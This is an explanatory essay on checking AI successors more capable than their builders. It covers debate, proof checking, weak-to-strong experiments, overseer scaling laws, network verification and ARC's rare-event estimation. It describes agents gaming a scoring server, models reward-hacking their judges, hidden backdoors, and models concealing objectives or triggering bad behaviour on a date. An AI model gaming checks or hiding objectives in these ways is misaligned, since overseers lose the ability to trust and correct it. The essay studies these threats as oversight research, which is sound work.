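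A single prover can also reach PSPACE, but the judge in a debate doesn't have to evaluate a formula at strange points, so a human could be the judge. The theorem's weakness is that it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know how many primes are in each half, and nobody could count the primes among all 600-digit numbers.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out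 in steps a person could judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

The alternative is to break a claim into a few large parts, challenge one of them, and break that one down in turn. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution.

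For example, let N be the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But Bob can't tell which one without factoring N, and if he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

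In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob give a probability for each claim instead of finding the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it, which makes each of Alice's claims 90 per cent likely. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she gains nothing on average by disputing his probabilities. They also correctly imply that N is not prime.

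Their theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself at least a certain average payoff, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Training that rewards her payoff should therefore favour correct answers, provided it finds the best strategies.

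The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she can answer every part of her own argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about each part add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so the conclusion is fairly stable. A proof with a thousand essential steps is much less stable, because a 0.1 per cent doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the result. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. Bob's workload also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so each claim can have only a few parts.

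The first version of this theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

### What a proof checker settles

Mistakes like this are a good reason to have computers check proofs. In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an AI had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The result is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's (2026) *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, but OpenAI also supplied a version in the proof language Lean.

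A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, still spent weeks checking it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and problem statement with the standard ones. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not quite the same theorem, because OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, a problem no proof checker would have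 detected.

A formal statement can easily be too weak in this way. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, used Lean to prove that a theory of particles that never interact satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theories. So a valid proof that some theory satisfies those axioms doesn't have to be about Yang–Mills theory.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simpler example of a bad statement. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the example is stated for natural numbers, and Lean counts 0 as one, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept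 the proof.

Reading a theorem's statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the same post, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

A builder who receives a machine-checked proof that a successor is safe will have to judge the proof's definition of "safe" in the same way, but without decades of physics to compare it with.

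### Showing that a system will never act badly

Suppose someone suspects that the valve controller has a bad objective. A single sensor reading that makes it open every valve at once would be a short witness that it can act badly, because anyone could check by running the program on that reading. It would also be strong evidence about the objective, but not conclusive, since the cause could be a bug, just as a bug could make a chess program designed to win give away its queen.

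The claim that the program will never act badly is about every possible reading, just as the claim that nothing adds up to 100 is about every selection. Many computer scientists believe that claims of this kind have no short witnesses in general. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and is also unproved. Like Rice's theorem, it is about whole families of questions, so a particular program can still have a short safety proof, for example if its only command to open a valve comes right after a check.

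A verifier may be unable to find a short witness of bad behaviour even when one exists. Suppose the program opens every valve only if the sensor reading spells out the two prime factors of N. Someone who chose N and knows its factors can trigger this at will and could prove the danger to anyone in a second. An inspector who only runs tests will almost certainly never see it, because finding the factors is much harder than checking them. An inspector who reads the code could spot the suspicious line if the code is readable.

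Interactive proofs can help in principle, because sum-check could show that the number of dangerous readings is 0. But in general no prover could add up the results for every possible reading, and someone would also have to write "acts badly" as an exact formula. In a debate, Alice could claim that the program is safe and Bob could try to name a dangerous reading. If Bob were certain to find one whenever it existed, his failure would prove the program safe, but a real Bob could not find the factors of N either. The theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only questions whose answer has a checkable proof whether it is yes or no, so a safe program would need a checkable proof that it never acts badly.

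A more general objection is that a witness is useful only if the verifier can recognise a bad act, and in many fields judging work is about as hard as doing it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that when a Go program far stronger than any human suggests a move, only someone who plays about as well as the program can tell whether the move is good. Similarly, someone who can't do scientific research may be unable to tell a promising research plan from one designed to fail.

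They reply that the judge doesn't have to evaluate the move directly. A second copy of the program can answer it with the best countermove, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar debate about a large software change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, the programmer traces the calculation, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

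This is a good reply when an argument ends in something the judge can check, as the rules of Go guarantee. In other fields, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show where this holds. The claim fails for obfuscated arguments, although tests with language models as debaters and judges have given some encouraging results. It is hardest to rely on when an action's consequences take years to appear. If two AIs disagree about whether an economic policy will do harm by 2040, they can narrow the dispute to a few forecasts, but the judge can't check which are right.

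## Experiments in which weaker models check stronger ones

Judges differ in whether they can follow an argument well enough to reach the truth, so researchers have to test this. They usually take questions with known answers, hide the answers from a weaker model or a person, and count how often that judge is right about a stronger model's work.

These experiments measure whether a model's answers are correct, not what its objective is. The valve controller that opens every valve only when a sensor reading spells out the factors of N would get full marks on any ordinary test of how well it runs the plant. Similarly, a model whose objective was to seem reliable until it had more power would answer exam questions as correctly as an honest one.

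### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

One way to study weak supervision is to let a weak model teach a strong one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

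(student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, its student gets 70 per cent, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 80 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that copy. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 had probably already learned a lot about these tasks, so the labels mainly served to identify which task to do. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to favour GPT-4's confident answers, even if they contradicted the labels, the share recovered rose to nearly 80 per cent.

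Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, although going through a series of models of increasing size helped. The task closest to alignment was predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent on this task, and using intermediate models did not help.

The problem may be harder with superhuman models. GPT-4's training data included many good human answers to questions like these, but nobody has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. A future model will probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes.

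A student model can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Burns and colleagues could tell when their students were right to disagree because they had the correct answers. A supervisor without those answers can't easily tell whether a student that disagrees is correcting the supervisor's mistakes or ignoring the supervisor's intentions.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a much higher score, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method also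 recovered 94 per cent on maths and 47 per cent on coding, which they had not used to develop it.

The 97 per cent figure probably overstates the agents' success. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so they could keep methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from the weak model, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. The result on maths is better evidence. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their set-up was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's judgements.

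Even if a method worked on every model, researchers would have used correct answers to find it. The builder of a superhuman successor will not have such answers, and would have to hope that a method chosen on easier problems still works on harder ones.

The study also gave AI agents a piece of safety research to do. Alignment researchers told Transformer, for its article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, that they have no standard test for whether such agents are trustworthy. Jan Leike, who worked on both the OpenAI and the Anthropic study, is optimistic about automating alignment research but conceded that the field is still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman.

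### Debate with weaker judges

The theory of debate assumes an ideal judge who checks whatever the debaters present, which real judges don't always do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming problems and grid puzzles, and had weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. They compared *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the model that produced the solution, with a version of debate in which the judge also hears from a critic that may agree or disagree.

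Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, and approving a wrong solution is the more important error to avoid when checking for danger. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

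Rebuttals made no difference either, so a single critique was about as good as a longer debate. This is a little disappointing because in theory each extra turn lets a judge settle harder questions, but these tasks may not have needed more turns.

Earlier results were also mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

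Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who answer without any help is a harder test of debate. On reading questions where only the debaters could see the text, debate improved the results of all but the weakest judge, but judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

The most relevant result for oversight came from cases where the strong model argued for the answer it actually favoured, which was wrong on 12 to 29 per cent of questions, depending on question type. Judges who questioned a lone consultant were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. After a debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

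Unlike the experiments above, those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. The five experiments recruited 507 people and covered little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no improvement. When groups of people decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

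The improvement for individuals is encouraging, but with about 100 people per experiment on average, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The experiment does show that debate can correct people who start with a false belief, as roughly half of the participants did by design.

The AI judges started much higher, both at 85 per cent. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79 per cent, although the fall could be chance. Judges who already know most of the answers are a poor stand-in for people supervising a far more capable system.

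A very weak judge may do better when the models it judges cooperate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a format in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges scored about 3 points lower.

### Using debate in training

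In these trials, nobody trained the debaters to win. Training is a tougher test because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will learn to say whatever convinces the judge, true or not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such training on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers of a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its verdicts served as the reward.

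Without debate, the judge grew more approving during training while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic argued against each solution, that share stayed close to its peak. The peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

The stability matters more than the two extra points. Without known answers, researchers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak removes much of that problem.

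The result depended on limiting the critic's arguments to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end up teaching models to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless designers restrict the debaters. However, a short limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Letting the first model reply to the critic helped when the judge was deliberately weakened, although it had not helped in the trials without training.

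In another experiment, they instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction because correct answers were rewarded more, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is the closest these studies come to testing goals, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than an objective acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. A model with a hidden objective could also give correct answers as long as they were rewarded. The judge's task would not expose this, since it was only to decide whether the final answer was right.

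### Success rates on a common scale

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, to measure how much weaker an overseer can be before it stops being effective. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

The researchers gave each model a general rating, based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in four games. They then fitted lines showing how these skills change as the general rating rises.

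They used the lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. If three checks each work 80 per cent of the time, the chain works 51 per cent of the time. The table gives their estimates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps for the game.

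| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acted at random would almost never win. All four rates fall as the gap between the weaker and stronger models widens, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent.

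Splitting oversight into several small steps, each with its own overseer, usually works better than taking one large step if the overseer would have the advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. If the opponent would have the advantage, a single step is best because every extra step is another chance for an overseer to lose.

In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill rose much faster with general ability than the overseer's. Stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked as the game required, and the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot.

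The table doesn't show that real oversight would fail nine times in ten. The researchers told every opponent to work against its overseer, whereas a real successor might not. On the other hand, a model playing a part in a story may be less capable than one really pursuing a goal. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and that the checks in a chain are independent, which is doubtful if the overseers have the same blind spots.

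### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent of questions, so when one is wrong, the other will usually be right. They will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If the real figure is 91 per cent, halfway between chance and complete agreement, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, so the second model would miss more than half of the first one's mistakes.

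*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this measure that also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they give the same wrong answer. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

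The correlation between similarity and the judges' scores averaged 0.84. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small models and found that students gained less from supervisors that resembled them. This makes sense because a supervisor with the same knowledge gaps as its student has less to teach.

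Using an overseer from another company may be a weaker remedy as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and it doesn't establish what causes the similarity. They measured mistakes about facts and reasoning, and two models could share all of those and still have different objectives.

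A judge's preference for models like itself could do more harm on work that has no answer key, where the judge's mistakes are harder to catch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so someone has to judge the results. The findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that a model similar to the one that did the work might be too generous a judge. A company that has an older model check its successor could face this problem, since the two will often come from the same family and share much of their training data.

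## What it costs to establish facts about a trained network

An overseer that judges a model only by its answers ignores the most complete evidence about it, the network itself. A trained network is a finite list of numbers and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. If its inputs have a maximum length, exhaustive search could in principle settle any exact question about its outputs. The obstacle for a single network is therefore usually the amount of computation required, rather than undecidability. Even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the search would have to cover more than 10^7,000 possible inputs.

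### Proving one fact about a network

Many networks are built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any sensor reading in a certain range can make such a network open all the valves in a chemical plant. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that questions of this form are *NP-complete*. They are in NP because a reading that opens the valves is a witness, which can be checked quickly by running the network on it. A fast method that always answered such questions would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

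The proof turns 3-SAT, with its list of three-variable conditions, into a network. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or c" needs a single ReLU:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

If all three variables are 0, y is 0. If one or more is 1, y is exactly 1, because the unit cuts off negative totals. A condition containing "not c" uses 1 − c in place of c. A final unit adds up the y values from all the conditions. With 50 conditions, the network can output 50 exactly when all 50 can be true together.

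A network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which the proof has to rule out. The formula that Katz and colleagues give for this fails because 0.5 passes their test. An easy fix is to require x − 2 × max(0, x − ½) to be 0 for every input x, since this expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The obvious way to answer such a question is to check every combination of ReLUs being on or off. Fixing which are on reduces the network to a linear formula that standard methods handle quickly, but 300 units have about 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and used it on 45 networks of 300 units each from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

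Tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, which two researchers had Claude write over two months, settled 3,108.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions were about it. Language models use the *transformer*, a design that is harder to verify. The competition's two transformer image classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow. A network with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times that size.

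Most of the questions also concern only inputs close to one known input. An example is whether a classifier keeps its answer when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Even these questions can take a long time to answer. For one set of problems, Kaulen asked 10,000 questions about each of six networks trained to make such proofs possible, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool that later won the competition ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. Proofs that cover every possible situation are feasible mainly for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five.

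Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. But when a tool reports that none exists, the user also has to trust the tool, because it usually supplies no proof that a separate checker could verify. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

A verifier could try to save work by finding the part of a network that produces some behaviour and studying only that part. Researchers call it a *circuit*. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of neurons, which is *sufficient* if, with all the other neurons removed, it still gives the same output as the whole network.

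The whole network is trivially a sufficient circuit, so the interesting task is to find a small one. Deciding whether one exists below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input. The harder version is to decide whether there is a circuit below that size that matches the network on every possible input. A judge can settle questions of this form by hearing one debater and then a reply, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

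Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Both limits also apply to finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions. One is to find a sufficient circuit and a neuron in it whose removal changes the output. Suppose we remove the network's neurons one by one, in any order. The full network gives the right output and, we can assume, the empty one doesn't, so some removal must change the output from right to wrong. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range known to contain such a removal, finds one in about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may be full of neurons that do nothing useful.

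It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one collection and weakly to every picture in another, because this only requires running the network on the pictures and recording the results. If someone suspects that 20 particular neurons are backups for one another, a computer can remove each of the roughly one million combinations of them in turn and check whether the output for a given input ever changes.

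These hardness results are about the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. They cite circuits that matched a network on the researchers' test inputs but not on others. However, a somewhat larger circuit than the smallest one would be enough for a builder who wants to know a successor's objective, provided that someone could understand it and that it also matched the network on untested inputs.

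### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much shorter on a task small enough to check completely. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

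The researchers worked out how the networks did this. A transformer's *attention* step gives each number in the list a weight, then uses those weights to average the information attached to the numbers. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so 50 got about 41 times as much weight as 47. The network then copied the number with the most weight.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every list. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on lists that mix several smaller numbers, because its outputs on the mixed lists are averages of its outputs on the simpler ones. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst possible order.

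The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation. For instance, they replace the large matrix of attention scores with a single rule that gives bigger numbers more weight, and then allow for the resulting error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
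| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is an excellent tradeoff, since it needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is a poor tradeoff, since it reduces the arithmetic by a further factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. The table of attention scores is a product of several smaller tables, each close to a simple pattern with a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total error came out orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee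 became worthless. The actual errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but there may be no short explanation of why not. These networks have one layer, and the problem could be far worse in large language models, which have dozens.

Better explanations help. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that followed the simple rule more closely. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. A new explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs of tighter guarantees than earlier explanations had. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a type of layer that the first networks lacked. All these proofs took a lot of human work, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026)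 identifies writing them by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It tries to build the proof from features that a second, automatically trained network picks out, but these features reproduced the original network less faithfully in its deeper layers.

A guarantee of average accuracy is also much weaker than a guarantee of safety. A network proven to be at least 95.3 per cent accurate could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 lists. The method works for any exactly defined score, so a builder could in principle use it to bound how often a successor acts badly. But if an act must not happen even once in a billion uses, the bound would have to be far tighter than any that the short proofs achieved.

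### Estimates without proof

Mathematicians often have good reason to expect a result they can't prove. For example, if we treat the centre column of Rule 30 as a series of coin tosses, we expect about half its cells to be black. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to estimate the behaviour of networks in a similar way. Its methods treat whatever an explanation leaves out as random, instead of assuming the worst about it.

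The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This fails for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three one-in-a-million conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Someone who knew this structure could estimate that chance from about three million samples, but seeing a catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples.

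The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An explanation therefore has to account for every important connection of this kind. ARC expects an algorithm, rather than people, to read these explanations, which may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly as long as the network or shorter, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. A second version of the conjecture adds that finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network did, up to a constant factor.

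In 2025, ARC found methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems with random ingredients, such as estimating how often a random list of true-or-false conditions holds. In 2026 it did the same for networks with random weights. The algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from a description of the range of possible inputs and works out, layer by layer, roughly how the values inside the network will be distributed, without running the network. For example, if the total reaching a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

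ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, however, because the researchers had not tuned it to their hardware. The method did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

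This matters for checking a successor because the behaviour a builder fears most may never appear in tests. In a talk summarised in *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimate from the weights could in principle give warning of this before 2032. The estimate would still need a program that recognises a catastrophic output, and ARC accepts that a cleverer model might fool that program.

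So far the method depends on the weights being random. Training creates specific patterns that the bell-curve approximation misses, and ARC has not yet found a general way to track them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation in 2026, writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems but cannot predict that rate by analysing the network. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but puts the chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the networks themselves below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

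Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a hostile builder can hide behaviour in a network so that no efficient inspection can find it. This is a serious concern for anyone who receives a network from a stranger, or from an AI that may have objectives of its own. It matters much less to builders who train a network themselves and control the process, since there is no evident reason ordinary training would hide anything that thoroughly.

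## Whether knowing a successor's objective is enough

A builder who cannot prove or estimate how a large network will behave may still be able to find out what it is trying to achieve. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would play or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would play competently.

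The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, generalises this. Anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves has to judge it by its properties, without predicting its exact actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the same idea to one's own future self. You might plan your driving route before visiting a new city, but you don't plan each step you'll take, because you trust yourself to work that out later.

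The case for relying on a successor's objective has three premises:

1. The objective has a far shorter description than the whole system.
2. It governs what the system does across many situations, including new ones.
3. Someone who doesn't understand the rest of the system can find the objective and read it.

If all three are true, a builder can check a successor's objective without a complete model of it. They were true of Deep Blue, whose programmers chose its goal, but each is doubtful for a trained network.

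### Short descriptions need shared concepts

An objective can have a short description if the builder and the successor already share the concepts it uses. "Win at chess" completely describes a goal only to someone who knows the rules of chess, though those rules fit on a page or two. "Keep the patients healthy" is almost as short, but spelling out what counts as healthy would take a large part of medicine.

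A successor may not share the concepts used to state the original objective. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *ontological crisis* for when an agent finds that its goal refers to things that don't exist in a better model of the world. Suppose a physician in 1600 had built a medical machine to keep each patient's four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) in balance. A successor that knew modern medicine would find no black bile to balance. It might aim for the patient's health, which was the physician's reason for wanting the balance, or for some fixed proportion of real fluids, which could kill the patient. The physician would also struggle to check the successor's objective. If it were to reduce the number of bacteria in the blood, the physician could read those words and still not know whether this was the original goal.

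Many goals would survive a change of concepts. Demski and Garrabrant note that people value things like tables and chairs, which belong to high-level descriptions of the world, so a revolution in physics can leave human values intact. Similarly, a controller can keep the pressure in a tank below a limit whether it uses the gas laws or models individual molecules, because pressure is a coarse-grained quantity. But Demski and Garrabrant do not explain what happens when the high-level concepts themselves change, as they did for the physician.

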